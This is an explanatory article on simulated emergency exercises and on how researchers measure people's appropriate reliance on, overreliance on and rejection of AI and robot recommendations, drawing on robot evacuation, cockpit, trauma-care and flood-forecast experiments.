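# Simulated emergency exercises and reliance on AI recommendations

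## What are these exercises, and how is reliance on AI advice measured?

A simulated emergency exercise is a rehearsal for a crisis. Fire services, flood managers, hospitals and armed forces hold these exercises so that people can practise their roles, find flaws in a plan or try out new equipment. Some exercises now include an AI system that recommends, for example, which district to evacuate or where to send a rescue team. This is a type of decision-support system, software that presents information or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Leaving the decision to a person helps only if they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Researchers can measure this skill fairly exactly, but designers have built few exercises to train it, and most of the evidence comes from studies that tested people, forecasts or planning tools.

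### The formats

The main American doctrine for civil exercises is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). It divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time.

The tabletop exercise belongs to the first group. A facilitator describes an invented event at a simulated moment and gives officials a list of problems, and they discuss how they would respond. FEMA wants participants reminded that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". The UK Government's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024) describes tabletops as lasting hours, not days. It also describes a harsher variant, the stress test, in which facilitators deliberately challenge the players' planning assumptions.

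Among operations-based exercises, a drill covers a single function in a single organisation, and evaluators compare the results with a set standard. In a functional exercise, managers and their staff handle a scripted stream of events in real time, but the crews and vehicles they send out usually exist only on paper. A full-scale exercise brings in several agencies and moves real resources. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, people may deploy to the scene and act as they would in a real incident. (The common phrase "full-scale drill" runs two of these together.)

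A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, describe the usual procedure at the US Naval War College, where all three work. Players develop courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, when and where, and they write orders. An opposing team does the same. A panel of experts then judges the outcome of the two sets of orders, sometimes using dice. Compton and colleagues regard wargames as a way to research how people decide under stress and with incomplete information, and they reject using them to forecast who would win.

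Serious games are games that people play for training, research or consultation. They overlap with what FEMA calls games, in which players follow clear rules, commit no real resources and see the consequences of their choices. A simulator reproduces equipment for the participant to operate, such as a cockpit, or surroundings to move through, such as a burning building in virtual reality. A laboratory simulation of a control task is simpler. The participant might watch gauges, track a target and respond to alarms on one screen while automation handles part of the work and the experimenter records every action.

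These differences affect how reliance on AI advice can be measured. In a tabletop exercise, officials say what they would do with a recommendation, usually as a group. In a simulator or a laboratory task, a person either follows the recommendation or doesn't, and the computer records the choice.

### Training people, testing tools, studying behaviour

Emergency planners use the word "exercise" for several activities. UK Standards' *Create exercises to practice or validate emergency or business continuity arrangements*, an occupational standard for emergency planners, defines an exercise as a simulation to validate a plan, rehearse key staff or test systems and procedures. Planners may reasonably want one expensive day to serve all of these purposes, but problems arise when someone treats a result obtained for one purpose as evidence for another.

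Suppose a county tries out an AI flood adviser in a one-day exercise. If the county wants to test the tool, it needs to know how often the recommendations were right and how quickly they arrived. If it wants to train its officials, it needs to know whether they handle the adviser better the following month than colleagues who didn't take part. If researchers want to study how officials respond to the adviser, they need some wrong recommendations, a record of each person's choices and a second group working under different conditions.

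These needs conflict in practice. A trainer who sees an official about to accept a bad recommendation will stop and explain, but a researcher has to keep quiet and let it happen. A tester wants the tool at its best, while a researcher may need it to fail at a chosen moment. Many experiments therefore contain planted errors, which are wrong recommendations that the designers include on purpose. Some trainers now use them as lessons too. The UK Government's model exercise report for planners states that the exercise was not an assessment of individuals' competence. That is sensible for learning, but it means nobody could later use such a report to work out who had followed bad advice.

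### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means acting on a recommendation. It differs from trust, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as observable behaviour and trust as an attitude. In its example, a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

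Questionnaires are a weak substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they went along with its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so people's answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Because the study's measure of behaviour was agreement alone, the correlation doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice.

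Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Algorithm aversion, a related term, is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgment even when the algorithm performs better. A single rejected recommendation is not enough to show algorithm aversion, since the person may have had good reason to reject it.

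The remaining terms come from older research on cockpits and control rooms. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a dispatcher sends a crew down a flooded road because the software recommended the route. If the dispatcher sends nobody to a burning warehouse because no alert appeared, that is an omission error. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and a complacent operator can still make correct decisions for months if the system makes no mistakes.

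*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and the review concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is a reason to doubt that exercises alone will fix the problem, although the review predates today's AI advisers, whose recommendations come with fluent written arguments.

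### Judge, take advice, revise

An official who orders an evacuation that an AI recommended may have relied on the AI, or might have ordered the evacuation anyway. To separate the two possibilities, researchers use a procedure from older work on human advisers. The participant makes a judgment alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final judgment, which may differ from the first.

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's first judgment differs from the AI's advice, because the final answer then shows whether the person followed the advice. If the two agree from the start and the person keeps that answer, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. If they agree and the person then switches to a different answer, it is doubtful whether this should be called reliance at all.

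Say a participant makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about evacuation and disagrees with the AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on 12 of the 20 and wrong on 8. The participant switches to the AI's answer in 9 of the 12 and in 4 of the 8.

| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Appropriate reliance on the AI | 9 |
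| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Appropriate self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance | 4 |

Underreliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and overreliance is 4 out of 8, or 50%. The overall acceptance rate of 65% (13 out of 20) doesn't show either rate. A second participant could accept all 12 right recommendations and 1 wrong one, and a third could accept 5 right ones and all 8 wrong ones. Both would also have an acceptance rate of 65%, but the second would end with 19 correct answers out of 20 and the third with 5.

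Many studies report the same results as rates of correct choices rather than errors. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of right advice that people adopt after initially disagreeing with it (75% here), and *relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that they resist after starting from the right answer (50%). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for both, along with two cruder measures, the switch fraction (the 65% above) and the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. If our participant had also agreed with the AI from the start in 30 further cases and kept those answers, the agreement fraction would be 43 out of 50, or 86%, even though the AI changed none of the answers in those 30 cases.

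Two experiments show why responses to correct and wrong advice should be measured separately, since a single score can hide a difference between them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so there was no sign that they had become better at catching errors. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people given explanations that listed the factors behind it, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people who received no examples.

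The percentages are also hard to compare across studies because studies define overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the older definition, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. Another ten counted only cases where the person's own answer had differed from the AI's advice.

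### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The scoring described so far treats every wrong recommendation as one the participant should have rejected, which is too harsh if nothing on the screen could have revealed the error.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, handle this by comparing the participant with an ideally rational person who sees the same information. They separate two ways of losing points: accepting too many or too few recommendations overall, and accepting the wrong ones. If each correct final answer in the example earns one point, the participant scores 13. Always following the AI would score 12, and never following it would score 8. If the information was good enough to settle every case, a rational person would score 20, and someone who accepted 13 recommendations but chose them perfectly would score 19. Of the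 7 points the participant lost, 1 therefore comes from accepting one recommendation too many and 6 from failing to tell good advice from bad, so telling this person to trust the AI less would not address most of the loss.

Now suppose the information gave no clue about whether the AI was right. Participants would do best to accept all 20 recommendations, because the AI is right more often than they are when the two disagree. By that standard, someone who accepts 65% relies on the AI too little, although the ordinary count shows 50% overreliance. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition because of contradictions like this one.

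*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the same complaint more plainly, distinguishing reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. In emergencies, too, sound decisions often look wrong afterwards. For example, an official may be right to evacuate a town that then stays dry. Under the cost-loss rule, the official should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. I think this means exercise designers can test judgment with a planted error only if participants have some way of finding it, such as a gauge reading that contradicts the recommendation.

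The two-step procedure makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but a duty officer whose screen opens with a recommendation may never form an independent view. Laboratory results could therefore understate how much a recommendation influences such an officer. The participants also differ from duty officers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

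### What disaster researchers have studied

Most research on AI in disasters has had a different focus. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies selected from searches of the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar. It sorts them into four overlapping groups: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training.

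The first two groups consist largely of systems. One platform, AIDR, combines volunteers' labels with machine learning to sort crisis messages on Twitter. DisasterResponseGPT, built on a large language model, drafts response plans within seconds for a person to check. Other projects match evacuees with temporary housing or coordinate drones. Success is usually measured by speed or classification accuracy, so these are tests of tools. Some entries don't even test a tool. Domfeh and Dancy set out to exclude purely theoretical work, but they describe one framework they included as primarily conceptual and short of empirical validation.

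The reported results for the simulation and training group also concern performance, although this group seems closest to the question of reliance. A platform for training volunteers in virtual reality reached 85% accuracy in generating response plans. An augmented-reality system that helps teams locate people through walls reduced the time for search-and-rescue tasks by 15%. Neither figure shows whether trainees learned to reject bad recommendations.

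A few of the studies look at how people respond to advice. In one experiment on anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment, participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. If that pattern holds for emergency staff, time pressure alone could explain much of their overreliance. Another study found that visual explanations can build people's confidence and still mislead them. Domfeh and Dancy write that researchers do not yet fully understand how explanations affect people under stress and heavy mental load.

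## Do people follow an AI or a robot in a simulated emergency?

A few research teams have staged emergencies, given people advice from a machine and recorded how they responded. The participants included students in a smoky corridor, airline pilots in a flight simulator and trauma clinicians working against a countdown clock.

### A robot in a smoky corridor

The best-known of these experiments appeared in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Paul Robinette, who ran it for his doctorate at Georgia Tech, and four colleagues invited people to a campus building, where a robot met them. The participants weren't told the study's real purpose. Robinette described the robot in a WUSF radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). It had a red four-wheeled base, a lighted sign with the words "emergency guide robot" and two arms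 holding illuminated wands. A hidden researcher steered it and no AI was involved, so the experiment tested how people respond to a machine that gives directions.

Each participant first followed the robot to a conference room, before any emergency began. The robot took an efficient route for half of them, but for the other half it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The participant then sat behind a closed door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

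All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. Robinette had expected those 13 to ignore it.

The robot did point these 26 people to an exit, however, so although they relied on it, half of them after seeing it make errors, this part of the experiment didn't test whether they would act on plainly wrong advice. Both groups also had a robot, so the experiment can't show where people would have gone without one. Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, says fire research has found that evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered. This suggests that few of the 26 would have chosen the back exit by themselves. The group that saw the robot's errors was also small. All 13 people in it followed the robot, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of following as low as about 75%.

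The researchers then tested worse robot faults on 16 more people. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (5 people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance (6 people). That leaves 5 people for the broken robot. In some trials, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

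Robinette said on the radio that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, 2 stayed beside it without heading for either exit, and 3 went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. The first 26 all followed it, so the five exceptions must come from the later trials, in which 11 of 16 people followed. The clearest evidence of overreliance in the experiment comes from the six people whom the robot directed to the dark room, most of whom did not take the safe way out.

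A guide can also delay people, as with the two who stayed put. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a later paper from the same line of research, warns that evacuees may wait for a robot, or a sign of one, before leaving. Waiting would be an omission error, and an experiment that counts only who followed the robot could miss it.

### Why did they follow it?

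Robinette and his colleagues suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people under time pressure were more likely to trust. Wagner also suggested, more broadly, that people believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes.

Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, though their scores for confusion changed noticeably. Few had noticed the exit sign. They had focused on the robot, which they said they trusted. A confused person who doubts that there is a fire and hasn't seen the sign has little to lose by going where a robot points. On this reading, the experiment provides less evidence about trusting a machine with one's life than its title suggests.

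*The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study of trust in robots, suggests nearly the reverse, that real danger makes people more likely to trust a faulty robot, perhaps because they hand over responsibility for the decision. The low realism scores count against this, although a smoke alarm can unsettle even someone who suspects a drill.

The idea that danger matters came from comparing physical experiments with virtual ones. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. Wagner also describes a virtual office evacuation with 114 participants, each paid $2, in which the robot took either an efficient or a roundabout route before the alarm. In virtual trials, people generally did not follow a robot that had already made mistakes. But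 people at a computer had no smoke, no alarm in the corridor and no physical robot in their way, so the comparison can't show which of these differences changed their behaviour.

In the virtual trials, a robot could regain people's trust through what it said. After taking a roundabout route, it apologised, promised to do better, or blamed a faulty camera or a wrong map. It did this either straight after the error or only when the participant had to choose an exit. In one of Wagner's charts, about 23% of people trusted the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. This is a worrying way to restore reliance, because a promise gives people no evidence that the fault has gone.

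Later physical trials have also found high rates of following. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) triggered a smoke alarm while unsuspecting people were taking part in another robot experiment. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, 95.28% followed. The 2016 result was therefore not unique to its setting, but the new figure measures willingness to follow a guide and doesn't show how often people follow one that is wrong.

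*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality design that would measure overreliance more directly. Participants experience a simulated shooting in a university building. Before the shooting, a robot makes two obvious navigation errors. It then recommends hiding when exits are nearby, and finally tries to lead the participant towards the gunman and away from exits that other characters have used to escape. For a baseline group, the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without advice.

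The design also addresses the possibility that participants follow a robot because they think the experiment requires it. They first spend two minutes exploring another building freely, and the robot tells them they may leave by any visible exit. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical trials, but do not say how often participants follow the robot.

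*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the risk that people will blindly follow a malfunctioning robot as one reason to build robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of leading them.

### Pilots choosing an airport

Most of the people in the corridor were students with no evacuation training. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) instead tested 32 airline pilots, one at a time, in a simulated Airbus A320. Each pilot had to choose a diversion airport, the place to land when a flight can't reach its planned destination. A tablet beside the simulator listed each surrounding airport's runways, weather and distance, and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

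Eight pilots used each of four versions of the display. The baseline version showed the table only after an emergency began and had no AI support. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began and put them at the top of the table. The third, which Zhang and colleagues call continuous support, also showed the table during normal flight. It highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red and adjusted the highlights when an emergency began, but it never recommended an airport. The fourth combined the highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

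The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It used so many criteria that pilots could hardly work out why an airport ranked where it did.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible option. All but two pilots chose that airport, including seven of the eight in the baseline group.

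In the second emergency, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Of the 32 pilots, 31 went to the recommended airport, Casablanca. The researchers had expected pilots to dislike it, because four other pilots had said beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But almost everyone in the baseline group also chose Casablanca, since it was about ten minutes closer, so we can't tell from this result whether pilots relied on the recommendation.

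The third emergency contained the planted error. A power cut had closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the other aircraft that would also be heading there. The researchers had told pilots that the AI used only the information in the table and had encouraged them to consider other factors. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room. They counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

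| Display | Support in normal flight | Support in the emergency | Overreliant choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | None | Highlights and recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlights | Highlights matched to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights | Highlights and recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between 6 and 1 was statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues estimate that recommendations multiplied the risk of overreliance by six, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the data are also compatible with no increase. If one fewer pilot in the recommendations group had chosen Hanover, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The difference would also not have been significant if the usual 5% threshold had been divided by three to allow for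 the three comparisons with the baseline. Groups of eight are too small to show that the version of AI support with a count of 3 is really better than the one with 6.

The pilots' reasons weaken the contrast further. Seven of the eight baseline pilots avoided Hanover, but only five of them mentioned traffic. The other two preferred Berlin because it was closer. Two pilots with recommendations gave traffic as a reason, as did three with continuous support and five with both. The recommendations group still has the lowest count, but a gap of 5 to 2 could easily be chance. The researchers also told any pilot who asked that Hanover and Berlin were among the airline's preferred airports, so some who chose Hanover had a reason besides the AI.

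The pilots' comments while deciding are more informative than the counts. The two in the recommendations group who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. A third pilot in the group did the same and still chose Hanover. Thinking independently helped, but it didn't guarantee that a pilot would remember the missing factor.

The highlights could mislead pilots even without a recommendation. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the display marked its braking conditions in red. Baseline pilots mentioned these conditions only in passing and said they were not critical. Many pilots who saw the highlights agreed that the runway was fine but still found the red hard to ignore. One said it had made him look more closely at Hanover. Removing the recommendation therefore doesn't remove the software's influence, because someone still has to decide what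 to colour red.

In the engine failure, all three AI versions were on average 85 to 119 seconds faster than the baseline, although the smallest of these differences was not significant at the 5% level. Pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support, because they had to check the recommendation. In the heart-attack scenario, the combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots using the combined version had already picked Casablanca as their plan for an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed it.

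Real cockpits have two pilots, and these pilots worked alone. A colleague might have mentioned the traffic.

### Trauma clinicians against the clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, put 35 clinicians from six American health systems under greater time pressure. Each watched 12 short videos based on real cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed a neurosurgical intervention. The spoken report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. The researchers chose borderline cases.

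Three of the videos had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's condition during the report and marked abnormal signs. Another six had the same display, but it also gave a recommendation for each of the two treatments once the report had finished. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. The researchers wrote the output themselves instead of using a working AI, so that they could control its accuracy.

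A technical problem removed one clinician's answers, leaving 816 decisions. Clinicians who received both information and recommendations had 1.80 times the odds of a correct decision compared with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98), which could be chance. The direct comparison between the two forms of support was not significant either, so it does not establish that adding recommendations works better than information alone. Neither form of support made decisions slower.

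It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendations. The two AI displays worked the same way until the report ended, yet the answers clinicians settled on during the report were right 64% of the time in videos that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in information-only videos. Part of this gap is an artefact, because wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted among those settled during the report.

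Mastrianni and colleagues also found no sign that correct recommendations led to more accurate decisions than wrong ones did (p = 0.47). They suggest that a conflicting recommendation makes clinicians think again, though only 16 wrong answers became right after a recommendation appeared.

In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on before the advice appeared, so they never saw it. Wrong advice was on the screen in 71 decisions, and clinicians gave a wrong answer in 34 of those, which is 48% overreliance by the older definition. In 26 of the 34, however, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared and kept it.

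The published counts allow the stricter scoring of reliance, which uses only the cases where a first answer differed from the advice:

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched to right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Stayed wrong | 51 |
| Right | Wrong | Stayed right | 29 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to wrong | 2 |

Overreliance on this measure is 2 out of 31, or 6%, and underreliance is 51 out of 66, or 77%. These clinicians were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Some may not have looked at the recommendations, as twelve said afterwards that they had ignored them. Several of these twelve thought the advice lacked nuance or wanted to know how the system had been trained.

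Videos also leave out the pressure of a team in the room. One surgical resident expected overruling the AI to be harder in a real case, assuming its makers had trained it to the best standard. Other clinicians worried that if they overruled it, colleagues would distrust them or lawyers would get involved. Overreliance in a hospital could therefore be higher than 6%.

### When people followed bad advice

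People seem less likely to follow wrong advice when they have already settled on an answer. In the trauma study, clinicians who had not yet answered saw a wrong recommendation 12 times, and their answer matched it 6 times. Clinicians who had already answered correctly switched in 2 of 31 cases. The comparison is suggestive at best, because clinicians who waited may have been facing harder cases. One pilot described the same precaution between people, saying that a captain who wants a useful second opinion should not name a preferred airport before the first officer has spoken.

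This protection also leads people to reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had to make a provisional decision first, or wait before seeing the advice, accepted fewer recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The 51 wrong answers that clinicians kept despite good advice fit that pattern. An emergency service might accept this drawback if it fears bad recommendations, but it should not if its staff are often wrong and its software is usually right.

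The effect of time pressure depends on whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. In the anchoring experiment described earlier, the AI's prediction came first, and extra time helped people move away from wrong predictions. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, people saw the advice after making a first decision, and extra time made them more likely to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. Time pressure apparently makes people keep whichever answer came first. Choosing when to show the advice is complicated by an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first. None of the participants in these experiments were experts in the tasks.

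People also make mistakes without time pressure. When Hamburg closed, the pilots had plenty of time and compared airports at length, but six of the eight who received only recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

Explanations don't reliably prevent overreliance. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation on a computer in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. This helps if the robot is right and the crowd is wrong, but it doesn't show that people became better at judging whether to follow the robot. In the wider research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations reduced overreliance in some experiments and increased it in others. They could also raise clinicians'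 confidence in a system even when the clinicians thought the explanations were poor.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the system had included in its calculations, for example whether the flying time covered the approach to the runway. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Asking what was included could have revealed that traffic was missing. A general warning that the AI ignored anything outside the table did not reveal this to most of the pilots who received recommendations, perhaps because nothing on the screen reminded them of traffic when they were choosing.

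People can act more easily on a fault they see while they are deciding. In the corridor experiment, the robot's earlier detour had little effect on participants' decisions once the alarm had sounded. They questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even after such errors, some people headed for the dark room.

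## What have flood exercises shown about acting on uncertain advice?

Researchers knew that Hanover airport was filling up, so they could call the pilots' choice of it overreliance. Flood advice is harder to judge because officials usually have to decide while a flood is only a possibility.

### When is a recommendation worth following?

Under the cost-loss rule, an evacuation makes sense when it costs less on average than staying put. Suppose it costs C whether or not a flood comes, and would prevent a loss of L if one did. If the probability of a flood is p, staying put costs p × L on average, so evacuating is cheaper on average when p is greater than C / L. An evacuation that costs £2 million and would prevent £10 million of losses therefore makes sense at any probability above 20%.

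To use the rule with an AI recommendation, an official needs to know how likely a flood is once the system has recommended evacuation. This can be much lower than the share of floods that the system catches. Take a system that recommends evacuation in 90% of floods and in 10% of other cases, and suppose that floods occur in 5% of the situations it assesses. In 1,000 situations, the numbers would be:

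| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends evacuation | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System does not | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 recommendations come before a flood, so the chance of a flood after a recommendation is 32%. The system catches nine floods in ten, but about two in three of its recommendations are false alarms because situations without a flood are 19 times as common as those with one.

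If evacuating costs 20% of the avoidable loss, the official should follow the recommendation, because the 32% chance of a flood is higher than that. If it costs 40%, the official should decline. Suppose the avoidable loss from each flood is 100. At a cost of 20 per evacuation, following every recommendation over the 1,000 situations costs 3,300 (140 evacuations and 5 missed floods), while never evacuating costs 5,000. At a cost of 40, following every recommendation costs 6,100, and never evacuating still costs 5,000.

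Ignoring the system was the cheaper policy for an official who faced the higher cost. A researcher who graded by outcome would misjudge this official. They would see 45 floods in which the official rejected correct advice, which looks like underreliance and perhaps algorithm aversion.

Other evidence can change whether evacuating is the right decision. Suppose an upstream gauge is twice as likely to be rising before a flood as at other times, whatever the system recommends. If the system recommends evacuation and the gauge is rising, the odds of a flood go from 45:95 to 90:95, a probability of 49%, and evacuating is right even at the higher cost. So we can't tell whether an official was wrong to reject a recommendation without knowing what acting on it would have cost and what else the official had seen.

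The rule also assumes that officials care only about average costs. In *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017) assess river forecasts for a risk-averse decision-maker. Such a person might reasonably evacuate at a probability below the cost-loss threshold, because they give a rare catastrophe more weight than its average cost.

### Paying for protection

The clearest test of whether people follow this rule is a game that Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016) ran at meetings in Vienna, Boulder and Bristol and described in *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*. They analysed worksheets from 129 players. Most were academics and the rest mainly professionals such as forecasters and engineers, and a majority had less than five years' experience.

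Each player protected a fictional town beside a river. They saw the river's current level and a probabilistic forecast of how far it would rise, drawn as a box plot with the median, the quartiles and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The town flooded if the level reached 90. Protection cost 2,000 tokens, and a flood without protection cost 4,000. After each decision, players learned how far the river had risen. They played two rounds of five cases, starting with 20,000 tokens, and the player with the most tokens at the end won.

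Since protection cost half the damage, the cost-loss threshold was a 50% chance of flooding. The river has an even chance of rising more than the median forecast, so a player with sound forecasts should have bought protection whenever the current level plus the median rise was 90 or more. But only about a third of the players had sound forecasts in the first round. Without telling the players, the researchers gave another third forecasts that ran too high and the rest forecasts that ran too low.

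Players with sound forecasts mostly acted as the median forecast implied. When the river was low, some did not buy protection even though the forecast clearly pointed to a flood. The low level was no reason to doubt the forecast, because players had already accounted for it when they added the forecast rise to the current level. This is underreliance in the strict sense, and it may be common wherever people can see a calm river and the forecast is a diagram.

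Players seemed to notice bad forecasts. On one river, the first and fourth cases had the same starting level, forecast and outcome. Of the 12 players there whose forecasts ran too low, about 80% went against the median forecast of a flood in the first case, but only about 20% did in the fourth. Arnal and colleagues suggest that these players had discovered the bias and were correcting for it. A simpler explanation is that most of them had just paid 4,000 tokens for ignoring a flood forecast.

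On another river, the only flood of the first round came at the very end, and the median of the forecasts that ran low missed it. Only about a quarter of the 11 players with those forecasts failed to buy protection. The rest overrode a wrong forecast, which is the closest this game comes to showing appropriate self-reliance. They had already seen four cases and may have learned to adjust the forecast upward, although cautious players might have bought protection anyway.

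Before the second round, the researchers auctioned sound forecasts to the highest bidders, and 44 players bought them. Players with a forecast spent on average 1.2 times the minimum possible on protection and damage, while those without one spent 3.1 times the minimum. The gap doesn't seem to be explained by better players being more likely to buy. Everyone who played badly in the first round and then bought a forecast played well in the second, and of the 59 who played well in the first round but didn't get a forecast, 57 played badly in the second.

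Players without forecasts could have done better by never buying protection. They would then have paid 4,000 tokens per flood instead of the necessary 2,000, or twice the minimum on any river. They actually spent an average of 3.1 times the minimum, which means they wasted a lot of money on protection they didn't need. On the river with one flood in the second round, most players without a forecast failed to protect against the flood and then paid for protection when no flood came.

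The forecasts were useful, but buyers paid on average about 1,000 tokens more for them than the forecasts saved. None of the six winners had a forecast in the second round. An emergency service could also overpay for an AI adviser, since advice can improve every decision and still cost more than it saves.

Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *An experiment on risk-based decision-making in water management using monthly probabilistic forecasts*, used a similar game for decisions that build on one another. *Risk-based decision making in water management using probabilistic forecasts* describes how players managed a reservoir and decided each month how much water to release. They worked out the release themselves from a forecast of the inflow, then saw the actual inflow and discussed the consequences. The simple rule leaves out how each decision affects later months. Water released in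 March can't be used in June, and water kept in March leaves less room for a flood in April.

### More information, more confidence

People usually make emergency decisions in groups. In *ANYCaRE* (Terti, Ruin and colleagues, 2019), players formed a crisis unit for an invented city, took roles such as forecaster or emergency manager, and had to agree on what to do. Forty-six people, including researchers, forecasters, civil protection staff and a class of ten undergraduates, played across four sessions in Finland and France. Three sessions simulated a flood and the fourth a windstorm.

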